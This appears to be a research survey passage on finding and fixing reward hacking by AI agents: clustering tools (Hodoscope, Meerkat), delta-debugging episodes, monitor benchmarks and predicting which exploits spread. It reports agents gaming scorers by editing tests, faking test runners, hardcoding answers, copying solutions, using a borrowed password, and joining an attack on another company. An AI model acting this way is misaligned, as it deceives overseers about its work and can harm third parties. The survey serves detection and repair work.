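A reader opens one of the first five episodes and sees that the scorer counts failures when it should count passes. Repair A requires all 20 tests to report a pass. Rescoring the twelve episodes with this repair lowers nine of them to zero, including the four with deleted files, though the reader has not opened those episodes. The reader then finds the second fault in one of the remaining three, and repair B converts every answer to a plain number before comparing it. Grouping the episodes by repair gives two exploits, one with nine episodes and the other with three.

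The three signature groups have a purity of 100% and an inverse purity of $(5+3)/12$, or 67%, when measured against the repairs. This splitting adds little work, because someone who reads one episode from each group reads three instead of two. Merging could be worse, because it can hide a fault. If the signature recorded only whether the test file had changed, the episodes that shut down the program and the episodes that use an object equal to anything would form one group of eight. A reader who opened one of those eight at random would have a five in eight chance of missing the second fault. Rescoring after repair A would correct the mistake, because three episodes would still have 100 points.

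The count also depends on choosing repair A. Someone who protected the test file instead would fix only the four deletions and find three exploits. Requiring 20 passes is the better repair because this small change covers both ways of avoiding the tests.

### Hodoscope

Hodoscope, which was used to find the copying in Commit0, helps people find unusual behaviour without specifying what to look for. It breaks each episode into single actions, such as one command or one edit. A language model then summarises each action in two lines, one for what the agent did and one for why. The summaries leave out the names of files and projects so that the same behaviour gets similar summaries on different tasks.

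Hodoscope turns the summaries into embeddings and places them on a two-dimensional map, with similar actions close together. It then compares groups of episodes, such as those from different models. If $\hat{f}_g(p)$ is the density of group $g$'s actions at point $p$, and there are $K$ groups, the density difference is

$$\Delta_g(p) = \hat{f}_g(p) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g' \ne g} \hat{f}_{g'}(p).$$

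A high value marks behaviour that is common in this group and rare in the others. The person reviewing the map can click on such an area and read the original actions, or follow a list that Hodoscope draws up by farthest-point sampling. The list starts with the action that has the largest density difference. Each later choice maximises

$$w(\Delta_g(x_i)) \cdot \min_{j \in S} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert,$$

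where $x_i$ is the action's position on the map, $S$ is the set of actions already chosen and $w$ is a weight that rises with the density difference. The second factor is the distance to the nearest action already on the list, so the reviewer doesn't read twenty copies of the same trick in a row.

Zhong and colleagues counted how many actions someone would have to read before reaching the first confirmed case of a known exploit.

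| Test | Exploit | Share of actions | Hodoscope | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | Copying from version history | 17.3% | 1 | 6 |
| SWE-bench, with the model iQuest | Copying from version history | 3.3% | 3 | 29 |
| ImpossibleBench | Changing test files | 1.1% | 4 | 91 |

They describe this as 6 to 23 times less review. The figures measure how soon a reviewer finds the first example, which is much easier than finding every exploit or grouping every episode correctly. On ImpossibleBench, the first 20 actions on the list included only 1.2 changed test files on average, partly because the list avoids repeats.

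Hodoscope separated several kinds of exploit when Zhong and colleagues compared GPT-5's actions on the impossible tasks with its actions on the original versions. In some clusters GPT-5 changed the tests, and in others it added code for special cases or kept hidden variables to satisfy the tests. Zhong and colleagues identified these patterns in less than ten minutes, after looking at 12 actions. The comparison favoured the method, because cheating was the only way to pass the impossible tasks and was unnecessary on the originals. Without the comparison between groups, the first changed test file came at position 62 on average instead of 4, and the position varied widely.

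A search for surprising gains could supply the two groups: flagged episodes and ordinary ones from the same tasks. Zhong and colleagues didn't test this. Like other methods that rely on contrast, this comparison should work best before an exploit becomes common. But an exploit that appears in only one episode may not form a visible cluster, even if its score is extraordinary, so someone still needs to read each flagged episode that doesn't fit a group.

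A person still has to judge each cluster, and a language model can be a poor substitute when the exploit is unfamiliar. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent looking up the fix in the version history, the model called this "a routine investigation step". It flagged the problem only after they described the exploit.

Adding examples from the clusters to a monitor's instructions produced mixed results. With six examples, GPT-4o-mini's AUROC for detecting reward hacking rose from 0.62 to 0.68. But at a false-alarm rate of 5%, the share of hacks that GPT-5.4-mini caught fell from 86% to 58%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the examples may have drawn the stronger model's attention away from other kinds of cheating. A lab that adds such examples should retest the monitor afterwards.

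### Meerkat

Some evidence is visible only when several episodes are compared. Stein and colleagues' Meerkat first arranges whole episodes into a hierarchy of clusters. It then gives an AI agent the clusters and a plain-language description of what to look for. The agent chooses which clusters to inspect, compares episodes and returns sets of episodes that together show a violation, with a suspicion score for each episode.

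Stein and colleagues designed Meerkat partly for distributed misuse, in which someone splits a harmful project into requests that each look innocent. They also tested it on reward hacking, using ImpossibleBench and TRACE, the benchmark from Deshpande and colleagues. The table gives average precision, or precision averaged over different levels of recall, where 1 is perfect. The simple monitor reads one episode at a time.

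| Test | Model | Meerkat | Simple monitor | Best of all other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse, about 120 episodes | Qwen3.5 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| Cyber misuse, about 600 episodes | Qwen3.5 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| ImpossibleBench, 100 episodes | Qwen3.5 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| ImpossibleBench, 100 episodes | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| TRACE, 100 episodes | Qwen3.5 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

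Meerkat loses to other methods in several of the detailed results, although Stein and colleagues say it does better in every setting. In both misuse tests shown here, the strongest alternative was an agent that searched without clusters. Meerkat's advantage over the simple monitor is much smaller for reward hacking than for distributed misuse, probably because a single episode usually contains enough evidence to identify a hack.

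Repetition across episodes can still settle a doubtful case. Meerkat examined runs from the top entry on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work through a command line. One task asks the agent to infer from data how several variables affect one another. In all five successful runs, the agent wrote down the correct answer without analysing the data, and referred to guidelines that did not appear in the transcript. Five such runs are hard to explain unless the agent already had the answer, though one alone might have passed for skill. On another task, the transcripts show that the entry's developers had supplied a file containing the answer.

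The best-known result comes from CyBench, a set of 40 security puzzles. Among 464 successful runs in a public collection, Meerkat's audit found 16 (3.4%) in which the agent had cheated, often by looking up a published solution. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, had earlier documented four cases. Stein and colleagues call this nearly four times as many, but the two counts come from different runs and models, so the ratio does not show that Meerkat finds four times as many exploits in the same data. The audit also needed manual correction. Of the 36 runs it had linked to published solutions, nine were legitimate, and in another 11 the agent tried to cheat, failed, and then solved the puzzle honestly.

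The agents in the 16 runs found different things online, including written explanations, official solution programs and the answers themselves. If episodes are grouped by the fix that would stop them, most of these would probably count as a single exploit, because blocking internet access would stop them all. Rescoring the saved runs could not show how the agents would have done without internet access. However, 11 agents failed to cheat and then solved the puzzle honestly, which suggests that some of the 16 would have succeeded anyway.

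## Shrinking an episode to the steps that earn the reward

Grouping reduces the number of episodes someone has to read, but each one can still be very long. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces HackBench, a set of 169 transcripts in which an AI agent games a machine-learning research task. The median transcript has 264 commands and over a million characters, and only one of its commands is part of the hack. Software testers have a similar problem with long inputs that crash a program, and they have had an algorithm for shrinking them for more than twenty years.

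### Delta debugging

Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, describe a procedure called delta debugging. Its minimising version, ddmin, removes pieces of an input that makes a program fail, and reruns the program after each removal:

1. Split the input into two parts of about equal size.
2. Test each part alone. If one of them still causes the failure, throw the rest away and return to step 1 with that part.
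3. If none does, test the input with each part removed in turn. If the failure persists without some part, discard that part and return to step 2 with the others.
4. If every removal stops the failure, split the input into twice as many parts and return to step 2.
5. Stop when each part is a single element and none can go.

Some cuts produce an input that the program can't process. The algorithm marks such a test as unresolved and treats it as if the failure had not occurred.

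Zeller and Hildebrandt tried ddmin on a report that the Mozilla browser crashed while printing a web page. They recorded 95 user actions, such as key presses and mouse movements, that led to the crash. After 82 tests, three actions were left: pressing P while holding Alt, pressing the mouse button on "Print", and releasing it. Another 57 tests cut the page from 896 lines of HTML to one. The 139 tests took 35 minutes on a 500 MHz computer. Trimming the remaining line character by character left only the tag that creates a drop-down menu, so the bug report could be reduced to "printing a drop-down menu crashes the browser".

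The result of ddmin is 1-minimal, meaning that removing any single element makes the failure disappear, but it may not be the smallest possible result. Suppose an agent moves a file out of the way before an exploit and moves it back afterwards. If the exploit needs the file in its original place at the end, removing either move alone could break it, while removing both would not. ddmin could therefore keep both moves. Ruling out every smaller combination would take up to $2^n$ tests for $n$ elements, which is infeasible for long episodes.

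ddmin needs $n^2 + 3n$ tests in the worst case, but at most about $2\log_2 n$ if a single element causes the failure by itself. For an episode with 264 commands, that is between about 16 and 70,488 tests. The last few removals can take most of the tests. ddmin cut a million random characters that crashed the Unix program flex to 2,122 in 494 tests, then took more than 10,000 further tests to remove one more character. Someone who only wants to understand an exploit can stop much earlier, because twelve commands are about as easy to read as eleven.

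### An eight-action episode

To apply ddmin to an episode, we need a test that replaces "does the program crash?" For a set of actions $c$, reset the environment, run only those actions in their original order, and score the result. The test is positive if the residual, computed with the original forecast, is still above the threshold:

$$r(c) > t.$$

Suppose an agent scores 100 on a coding task where the forecast was 40 and the usual spread is 10. The threshold is 3 spreads above the forecast, so any score above 70 counts as excess reward. The agent took eight actions. In action 3 it wrote a fake test runner that reports a pass for every test, and in action 6 it changed a settings file so that the scorer loads the fake. Action 4 wrote a partial solution, and the others listed files, read instructions and ran tests. The table shows every test ddmin runs, except repeats.

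| Test | Actions kept | Excess reward? | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | No | |
| 2 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | No | Split into four parts |
| 3 | 1, 2 | No | |
| 4 | 3, 4 | No | |
| 5 | 5, 6 | No | |
| 6 | 7, 8 | No | Remove one part at a time |
| 7 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | Yes | Discard 1 and 2 |
| 8 | 3, 4, 7, 8 | No | |
| 9 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | Yes | Discard 7 and 8, then split into single actions |
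| 10 | 3 | No | |
| 11 | 4 | No | |
| 12 | 5 | No | |
| 13 | 6 | No | Remove one action at a time |
| 14 | 4, 5, 6 | No | |
| 15 | 3, 5, 6 | Yes | Discard 4 |
| 16 | 3, 6 | Yes | Discard 5 and stop |

Tests 10 and 13 already showed that neither action 3 nor action 6 is enough alone, so the result is 1-minimal. Together, the two actions earn 100 points without solving the task.

ddmin is wasteful for an episode this short. Trying to remove the actions one by one would find the same pair in eight tests, plus two to check it. ddmin saves effort on long episodes with a short exploit, where it can discard dozens of commands at once.

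The test has to be specific enough to track one exploit. Zeller and Hildebrandt shrank 1,000 random characters that crashed nroff, a text formatter, to two characters when any crash counted. When they required the program to crash at the same place in its code, 60 characters remained, so the two characters had triggered a different bug. An episode with two exploits could likewise shrink to either one. Comparing both the score and the scorer's log with the originals would help prevent this.

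A different problem arises when an exploit adds to the reward for honest work. If honest work earns 40 points and an exploit adds 35, the exploit alone scores only 35, too little to pass the test, so ddmin keeps the honest work too. Zeller and Hildebrandt's general algorithm, dd, suits this case better. It looks for a small difference between a version that triggers the failure and one that doesn't, and it can leave everything else in place. On the one remaining line of Mozilla's HTML, dd needed seven tests, while ddmin needed 26. In the eight-action episode, dd can stop after five tests, having found that actions 3, 5, 6, 7 and 8 earn the excess and that removing action 3 loses it. This shows that action 3 is necessary but doesn't reveal that action 6 is also necessary.

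### When later steps depend on earlier ones

If the agent created a folder in step 10 and wrote its exploit there in step 50, removing step 10 makes step 50 fail. ddmin then keeps step 10, which is harmless but makes the result longer. Deleting step 10 from the transcript and leaving the later outputs unchanged would be worse, because the transcript would then describe an episode that could never have happened.

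*Validity-Preserving Delta Debugging via Generator Trace Reduction* (2024) solves a related problem for programs that generate test inputs. It shortens the record of the generator's execution and runs the generator again, so the shorter input is still valid. For episodes, the equivalent is to run the remaining commands in a fresh environment and use whatever outputs they produce.

It also helps to remove related steps together. According to *WDD* (2024), methods that treat a structured input as a tree do much better than methods that treat it as a flat list. An episode could be divided into experiments, then files, then commands, so that one test can remove a whole irrelevant experiment. *WDD* itself splits inputs by the size of their elements as well as their number. Agents' commands vary greatly in size. For example, one may list a folder while the next writes 400 lines of code.

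Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *VERSE*, shortened real agent runs from about 300 software repair tasks, each with one failed and one successful run by the same agent. A language model proposed which steps to keep, and the researchers ran the kept commands in a fresh copy of the environment. Each message or tool output counted as a step. They accepted a shorter version of a failed run only if it failed exactly the same tests. For one 103-step run that failed 14 tests, they rejected two proposals that reproduced only five of those failures, then accepted one with 12 steps.

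Shortening worked on 79% of the failed runs, and the median length of a failed run fell from 129 steps to 8. About 69% of the accepted versions were the language model's first proposal, which is good evidence that a language model can propose useful cuts.

These were ordinary coding runs, though, not reward hacks. The agent could also continue working after the last kept command, so some of the shrinkage may come from the agent redoing work the researchers had removed.

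### Environments that behave differently each time

A single replay can mislead if the environment is random. The Q\*bert bug worked in 8 of 30 test games, so someone would need ten replays for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Suppose the excess reward appears in 90% of replays when the replayed actions include the whole exploit, and in 10% of replays, by luck, when they don't. With one replay per test, the chance that all 16 tests in the example give the right answer is $0.9^{16}$, or 19%. Taking the majority of five replays per test raises this to 87% but requires 80 replays instead of 16. Taking the majority of nine raises it to 99% and requires 144.

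Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) tested this kind of repetition in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, using an elevator control program and a simulated rover. The rover is a reasonable stand-in for a trained agent because a neural network steers it. Their basic method groups the original failures by type and picks the most common type. It then runs each shortened test 30 times and uses two statistical tests to check that the shortened version causes that type of failure about as often and in about the same way.

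One elevator test simulates a day of traffic with thousands of passengers, so running it 30 times at full length would take two to three hours. A faster version of the method therefore runs each candidate once and keeps cutting if the failure looks typical of the original failures. It does the 30 runs only when a result is doubtful or the search is about to finish, and returns to an earlier version of the test if the check fails. Its median time was lower in all six elevator scenarios, but the difference was statistically significant in only two.

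In the elevator scenarios, the shortened tests also reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals. With both methods, they reproduced it 100% of the time in three of the six scenarios. Valle and colleagues explain that cutting irrelevant stretches removes chances for the run to go differently. The same should hold for an exploit late in a long game, since a replay that starts shortly before the exploit has less time to diverge.

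### Replaying, editing and resampling

Replaying fixed commands doesn't call the model, so it also avoids randomness from the agent, which may choose different actions each time, even from the same starting point. A replay shows which recorded actions earn the reward, but not why the agent took them. If the agent read the scorer's code in step 5 and exploited it in step 60, removing step 5 from the replay doesn't change the reward, because reading a file doesn't change the environment.

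To find out whether reading the code led to the exploit, someone has to resample the agent by restoring the episode to a chosen point and letting the agent continue from there many times, with and without that step. If the agent uses the exploit in 8 of 20 continuations after reading the code and in 1 of 20 without reading it, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. Resampling takes a lot of compute because each continuation is a new run of the agent. It is more useful for changing the agent's training than for repairing the scorer.

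A third option is to edit the final submission. If an agent writes a whole program in one command, removing commands can't separate the exploit from the rest. Instead, ddmin can remove lines or functions from the submitted file and score what remains. *TRIM* (2026) uses a related method to cut surplus code from coding agents' patches, guided by the record of how the agent wrote them. The paper compares this method with a version of delta debugging that removes blocks of changed lines. Both methods check each candidate with the task's tests.

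When the scorer is faulty, such editing removes everything the scorer doesn't reward. If a program passes because it returns an object that Python treats as equal to anything, the editing can remove all the code that attempts the task and leave the object. The method can't isolate an exploit that left no trace in the submission, as when an agent deletes the test file.

### What removal can prove

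Minimisation can help to confirm an exploit as well as shorten it. In the eight-action episode, removing actions 3 and 6 leaves the agent's honest partial solution, which scores 40, as forecast. Those two actions therefore caused the whole excess. The result of removing an exploit depends on how the exploit relates to the honest work.

| Source of the gain | Only the suspect steps kept | Only the suspect steps removed |
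|---|---|---|
| Exploit that replaces the measurement | Excess remains with no solution | Honest solution gets its ordinary score |
| Exploit that replaces the work, such as a copied answer | Excess remains | Nothing is left to score |
| Exploit that adds points to honest work | Excess usually disappears | Score falls to the forecast |
| Real skill | Excess may remain | Score and quality both fall |
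| Exploit spread over many steps | Excess mostly disappears | Excess falls only a little for each step |

Legitimate successes can also depend on a few steps. When Wang and colleagues shortened the successful runs, the median run still solved its task with 4 of its 127 steps, again with the agent free to continue afterwards. So shrinking a run to a few steps doesn't prove it was an exploit, and someone still has to read those steps to see whether they do the task.

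A fall in the score after a step is removed is also weak evidence of an exploit by itself. Wang and colleagues damaged single steps in runs that had solved their tasks, and 35.7% of the 3,868 changes made the run fail. As a rough guide, suppose that removing a suspect step eliminates the excess reward in 95% of exploits and 36% of honest successes. If 38% of flagged episodes are exploits, as in the earlier example with normal residuals, seeing the excess disappear raises the probability of an exploit only to about 62%. An independent measure of quality, such as hidden tests, makes the evidence much stronger, because removing an exploit lowers only the score, while removing the key step of an honest solution lowers quality too.

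If no small part of the episode accounts for the gain, real skill becomes more likely, but gaming can also be spread over many steps. For example, an agent might try 300 versions of a model and keep the one that scores best on the test data. Removing any one trial would barely change the score. One HackBench transcript has 383 hacking commands. Removing all commands of a suspicious kind at once, such as those that read the test answers, would detect this kind of gaming better than removing commands by position.

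### An agent that tests its own explanations

STITCH, the fuzzing system in *Automatic, Expressive, and Scalable Fuzzing with Stitching*, automatically shrinks each crashing test and turns it into a small standalone program. A language model agent then removes more code, simplifies the values and tests a suspected cause by comparing versions with and without it. The agent compiles and runs every version it tries, then reports the probable cause and marks the crash as a security bug, a stability bug or a misuse of the software.

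On 33 benchmark programs, the agent discarded 221 of 265 crashes as misuse. After people removed duplicates from the rest, 30 of the remaining 43 bugs (70%) were real. The next-best tool based on language models discarded 8 of 50 crashes, and 12% of its remaining bugs were real. The difference in triage explains part of that gap. In a larger trial on open-source projects, the agent produced 3,371 distinct reports and marked 2,427 (72%) as misuse.

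A similar agent could remove steps from flagged episodes, replay the shortened versions and discard episodes in which the gain came from honest work. It would still need to know what the designer wanted. STITCH found a combination of settings that made libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image library, write outside its allotted memory. The maintainers decided that users were not allowed to combine those settings, and changed the documentation instead of the code. The short reproducer made the cause clear, but people still had to decide whether it was a bug.

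### Finding the steps by reading

Reading a transcript takes less work than replaying it dozens of times, and HackBench measures how well language models can find the exploit that way. The commands are numbered, and the model acting as monitor has to return the numbers of those that make up the hack. Li and colleagues compute precision, recall and F1 for each transcript and average them over all 169 transcripts.

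| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 73% | 65% |
| Muse Wonder | 68% | 65% | 61% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55% | 69% | 53% |
| Kimi K3 | 57% | 54% | 53% |
| GLM-5.2 | 37% | 33% | 32% |

The three other monitors scored between 39% and 52%. Every transcript contains a hack, so the results don't show how often a monitor would flag a transcript without one.

Only 41 of the transcripts contain natural hacks. For the other 128, GLM-5.2 inserted hacking commands into a transcript and rewrote the later outputs to match. This gives precise labels, but the inserted commands never ran, so replaying them could produce different results. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 checked the insertions, and people settled disagreements. GPT-5.6 Sol picked candidates for the natural hacks. These last three models were also among the monitors tested, so the benchmark may underrepresent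 hacks that they fail to recognise.

Wang and colleagues found a similar weakness in ordinary coding runs. They planted single faults and asked a language model what had gone wrong. The model's list of possible causes included the right type of fault 98.7% of the time, but the model named the exact step only 36.9% of the time and came within one step 57.3% of the time. On 208 failed runs annotated by people, its first choice was a step the annotators had marked 22.6% of the time, compared with 9.7% for a random guess.

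These error rates are tolerable if the monitor only proposes steps and a replay tests them. For a flagged episode, someone can remove the commands the monitor identifies and replay the rest five times. If the excess disappears and the honest work still gets its usual score, the search can end after 5 replays, instead of the 80 that ddmin needed in the eight-action example. If the excess remains, the monitor has missed at least part of the cause, and ddmin can search the remaining commands.

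## Deciding which exploits to fix first, and fixing them

An effective search will find exploits faster than people can fix them, so someone has to choose which to fix first. Software testers usually start with the bug that causes the most crashes, the one an attacker could do the most with, or the one least like those they have already seen.

### How software testers choose

Windows Error Reporting collects crash reports from about a billion machines, sorts them into buckets and ranks the buckets by frequency. *Debugging in the (Very) Large* (Glerum, Kinshumann and colleagues, 2009) reports that developers use the buckets to set priorities. A former Microsoft employee told The Awl (*The Errors of Our Ways*) that developers received an email listing the top ten crashes in programs they had worked on. He called it "the wall of shame", and said people did nothing else until they had fixed their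 part of it. According to Microsoft slides from 2010, the system helped 700 companies fix thousands of bugs.

Frequency is a sensible guide to which bugs to fix first when every report is a crash that some user suffered. A fuzzer's counts are much less useful, since they depend on how the fuzzer generates its inputs. One of the nine cxxfilt bugs caused 31,103 crashes and another caused two, but the first was not 15,000 times as important. In training, counts matter again, because each rewarded exploit helps shape the agent's next update.

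Testers can also rank bugs by likely severity, which they estimate from the crash itself. If the input controls where the program writes in memory, an attacker may be able to take over the machine. If the program tries to read from address zero, it usually just stops. A rare bug of the first kind therefore ranks above a common one of the second. These exploitability ratings are educated guesses, because the tester has seen only a failure and not an attack.

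Ranking cases by how much they differ works well for a large unsorted pile. Regehr, in *Fuzzers Need Taming*, describes the usual routine as starting the fuzzer, going home, and later reporting each important new issue, which is a lot of work if there are a few thousand failing cases. Chen, Groce and colleagues, in *Taming Compiler Fuzzers* (2013), reorder the pile so that different bugs appear early. Their rule, furthest-point-first, always picks the case least similar to anything already picked. Hodoscope orders its reading list by the same rule, with weights added.

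Chen and colleagues report success on 3,799 failing cases from 46 bugs in a C compiler and 2,603 from 28 bugs in a JavaScript engine, or roughly 80 to 90 cases per bug. Pei, Christi and colleagues write in *Taming a Fuzzer Using Delta Debugging Trails* that earlier work of this kind shrank each case with delta debugging before ordering the results, so that irrelevant material would not make two cases look different.

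### Four exploits in six orders

Suppose a week of training on 500 coding tasks produces 1,143 confirmed exploit episodes, which fall into four groups.

| Exploit | Episodes | Typical residual | Weekly growth | Tasks it works on | Worst effect outside the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded answers | 900 | 3.2 | None | 30 | Useless code |
| Edited test file | 200 | 4 | Doubles | 500 | Loss of checks that other people rely on |
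| Broken timer | 40 | 60 | None | 1 | None |
| Borrowed password | 3 | 3.5 | Doubles | 3 | Access to other people's data |

In the last group, the agent found an administrator's password and used it to read the answers on another machine. To rank the groups by difference, suppose hardcoding differs from editing the tests by 2 on some scale, from the timer exploit by 6 and from the password exploit by 9. Editing the tests differs from the timer exploit by 5 and from the password exploit by 8, and the timer and password exploits differ by 7. Furthest-point-first, starting from the largest group, then gives the order in the third row.

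| Rule | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Hardcoding | Edited tests | Timer | Password |
| Severity | Password | Edited tests | Hardcoding | Timer |
| Difference | Hardcoding | Password | Timer | Edited tests |
| Size of gain | Timer | Edited tests | Password | Hardcoding |
| Number of episodes in four weeks | Edited tests (3,200) | Hardcoding (900) | Password (48) | Timer (40) |
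| Spread across tasks | Edited tests | Hardcoding | Password | Timer |

A team with time to fix only one exploit would choose a different one depending on whether it ranked them by frequency, severity or size of gain. Editing the tests ranks first by growth, but it ranks last by difference from the other exploits because it resembles hardcoding the answers.

Differences between episodes are useful for deciding which to read. Someone who opened 20 of the 1,143 episodes at random would have only about a 5% chance of seeing a borrowed password, while the second episode chosen by furthest-point-first shows one. But an unusual exploit isn't necessarily important, so the rule should have little influence on what to fix.

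A reasonable way to prioritize repairs is to divide the damage each exploit will do if it stays by the hours needed to fix it. Estimating the damage requires judging how much worse one kind of episode is than another. Episodes with edited tests and episodes with the password are doubling at the same rate, so the first kind will always be about 67 times as common. When both repairs take equally long, the password should come first if one such episode is more than 67 times as harmful as one with edited tests, and most people would probably say it is.

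The number of tasks a flaw affects matters to both parts of that ratio, since a flaw in a shared scorer affects every task and one repair can fix it everywhere. BenchJack, an automated system for attacking benchmarks, found 219 flaws in ten popular ones, and most affected either a single task or every task in the benchmark. Wang, Li and colleagues, who built BenchJack, note in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) that many task-specific flaws barely changed the share of tasks an attacker could exploit, while one design flaw could expose them all. The flaws that affected the most tasks usually came from running the agent and the scorer in the same environment, or from trusting output that the agent could alter. Ranked by severity instead, the worst class was scorers that execute code supplied by the agent, although those flaws often needed a separate exploit for each task.

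### Large gains and serious harm

The size of a gain depends on the scorer's scale and flaw, and has little to do with what the agent did to get it. On one KernelBench problem, an agent recorded a speedup of 93,862× by slowing down the reference program its code was timed against, and the only damage was an incorrect score (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026, *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*).

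In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) describes a faulty repair to part of a login system, found in the data used to train a coding model. The agent's version passed every test, but it no longer required an encrypted connection or checked how requests were signed. It received the same reward as a correct repair, so its residual was no larger, even though anyone who used the code would have been exposed to attack.

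Conduct can be much worse without raising the score further. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation joined an attack on another company, Hugging Face, to get an ordinary passing score, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

The size of a gain still matters for published results, because one huge value can dominate an average. It matters less for what the agent learns, because GRPO normalises rewards within each group and gives a lone success about the same advantage however far it beat the rest.

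### Predicting which exploits will spread

Growth is the hardest of these quantities to estimate, because one week's count is a poor guide to the next month. Three recent projects try to predict growth for language models.

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) predict when reward hacking will take over a training run, meaning the first step at which at least half of the episodes contain it. They trained two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, on programming problems in 325 runs, using about 9,000 GPU hours. The scorer had one of two loopholes, which let the model either supply its own test function or hardcode the answers to example tests shown in the prompt.

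SimHack does not train a language model. For each problem it tracks the chances that an attempt will be correct, a hack or something else. At every simulated step it draws a batch of attempts $B_t$ from those chances, then updates them:

$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t) \odot S_t + \beta(B_t).$$

Here $S_t$ holds the chances for all the problems, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. $\alpha$ strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, and $\beta$ adds new ones, including some that spread from one problem to another. SimHack learns both from real runs.

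In the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict the median takeover step in eight unseen training set-ups for the larger one. The typical error was 11.3%, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual order was 0.85. Estimates from five real runs of the same set-up were worse, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67. Runs vary so much that a median of five is noisy, while the simulator uses data from other runs and can repeat its simulation a hundred times. However, the test covered only eight set-ups, all of which drew on the same pool of problems.

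The results are a reason not to rank exploits by frequency. A model that hacked more often before training could take longer to reach the halfway point. In the runs with visible examples, ordinary wrong programs that happened to pass the examples were common at first and obvious hardcoding was rare, but hardcoding eventually dominated.

SimHack estimates how strongly a rewarded hack on one problem raises hacking on the others, so a team could repair the problems with the largest effect first. Deng and colleagues also used it to choose the order of the problems. The four orders they selected delayed the takeover by 97% on average compared with four standard ones. Starting with easy problems made the takeover happen earlier, as did making more attempts per problem. More attempts are more likely to include a rare hack. If a hack appears in one attempt in a thousand, 16 attempts have a 1.6% chance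 of including it and 64 have a 6.2% chance.

All this requires labelled examples of the hack from earlier runs, so SimHack can rank known exploits but can't find new ones.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, ask which of several exploits a model will adopt first. Their scorer is a language model that judges answers to mathematics problems. Some judges accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. For each such pattern, Lyu and colleagues measure how often the untrained agent produces it, $\hat{p}$, and how often the judge accepts it, $a$. With 256 responses per training step, the expected number of rewarded ones is

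$$\text{exposure} = 256\,\hat{p}\,a.$$

A pattern that makes up 4% of responses and fools the judge 30% of the time has an exposure of 3.1, while one that makes up 0.5% and fools it 90% of the time has an exposure of 1.2. The model should find the first pattern sooner, although the second is the worse flaw in the judge.

Only 19 of 174,760 ordinary responses contained any of the 14 patterns, so the agent would probably never have learned them in a short run. Lyu and colleagues therefore added the patterns to the agent's earlier training data at different rates. A pattern took hold in 12 of their 36 main runs, which used seven judges. In each of those 12, the first pattern to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. Ranking by the judge's weakness alone predicted the first pattern correctly in 6 of the 12, and ranking by the agent's habits alone did so in 2. In six further runs with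 just two patterns, at 3% to 3.8% of the data, the first pattern to take hold was again always the one with higher exposure.

In four more runs, Lyu and colleagues simulated a repair by rejecting one pattern outright. When they blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, the winner was the same as before, so the repair had targeted the wrong pattern. When they blocked the previous winner, another pattern took over, and the first takeover came only 10 or 20 steps later than before. Fixing the top exploit may therefore gain very little time if the next one is close behind.

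Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the agent solved in one or two of eight attempts. Early in training, the easily fooled judges accepted roughly 20% of responses to these problems and 64% of responses to easy ones. In a group of eight, a rewarded response therefore had a residual of about 1.9 on the hard problems and 0.7 on the easy ones. Passes on hard problems are more surprising and more strongly reinforced, which is a good reason to look at surprising passes early, even though the size of the residual is a poor guide to harm.

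The evidence comes from one model with 1.5 billion parameters, runs of 300 steps and patterns that the researchers already knew. Exposure predicts only the first takeover. In several runs, the first pattern to take over was later replaced by one that fooled the judge more often.

Measuring $\hat{p}$ directly takes a huge number of samples when an exploit is very rare. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tried importance sampling, which makes a rare event more common and then corrects for the change. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of GPT-OSS-20b on examples of exploits that contained no reasoning. They then let the copy reason about the same problems and had the original model continue from the first few words of that reasoning. If an opening has a one-in-a-million chance of coming from the original and a one-in-a-hundred chance of coming from the copy, each exploit that follows it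 counts as one ten-thousandth of an exploit.

The absolute estimates were far too low early in training. At the first checkpoint, the estimate was 3 in a billion, while the measured rate was about 3 in 10,000. Most early exploits followed ordinary reasoning that never mentioned cheating, so openings about cheating missed them. The trend in the estimates was more useful. Its slope over the first few checkpoints perfectly separated the exploits that would later exceed a 10% rate from those that would not (AUROC 1.00). With openings written by Claude, the AUROC was 0.52, close to guessing.

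There were only 16 cases, however, and EleutherAI considers the task too easy. It mostly required telling a model trained on exploits apart from models trained on other data. The researchers also used fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, so the method is still untested on runs where the agent finds exploits itself.

### Repairing the scorer or penalising the agent

After choosing an exploit to address, a lab can repair the task or scorer so that the exploit no longer earns reward, or it can leave the fault in place and penalise the episodes that a monitor flags.

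METR favours repairing exploits. If cheating no longer works, training can't reinforce it, whereas penalising detected cases may hide the problem without solving it. Repair also protects later models. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) judged 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks and found that GPT-5.6 Sol had improperly used a project's version history 84 times, and GPT-6 Astra once. A lab that looked only at Astra's runs might leave the history in place, and a later model could start using it again.

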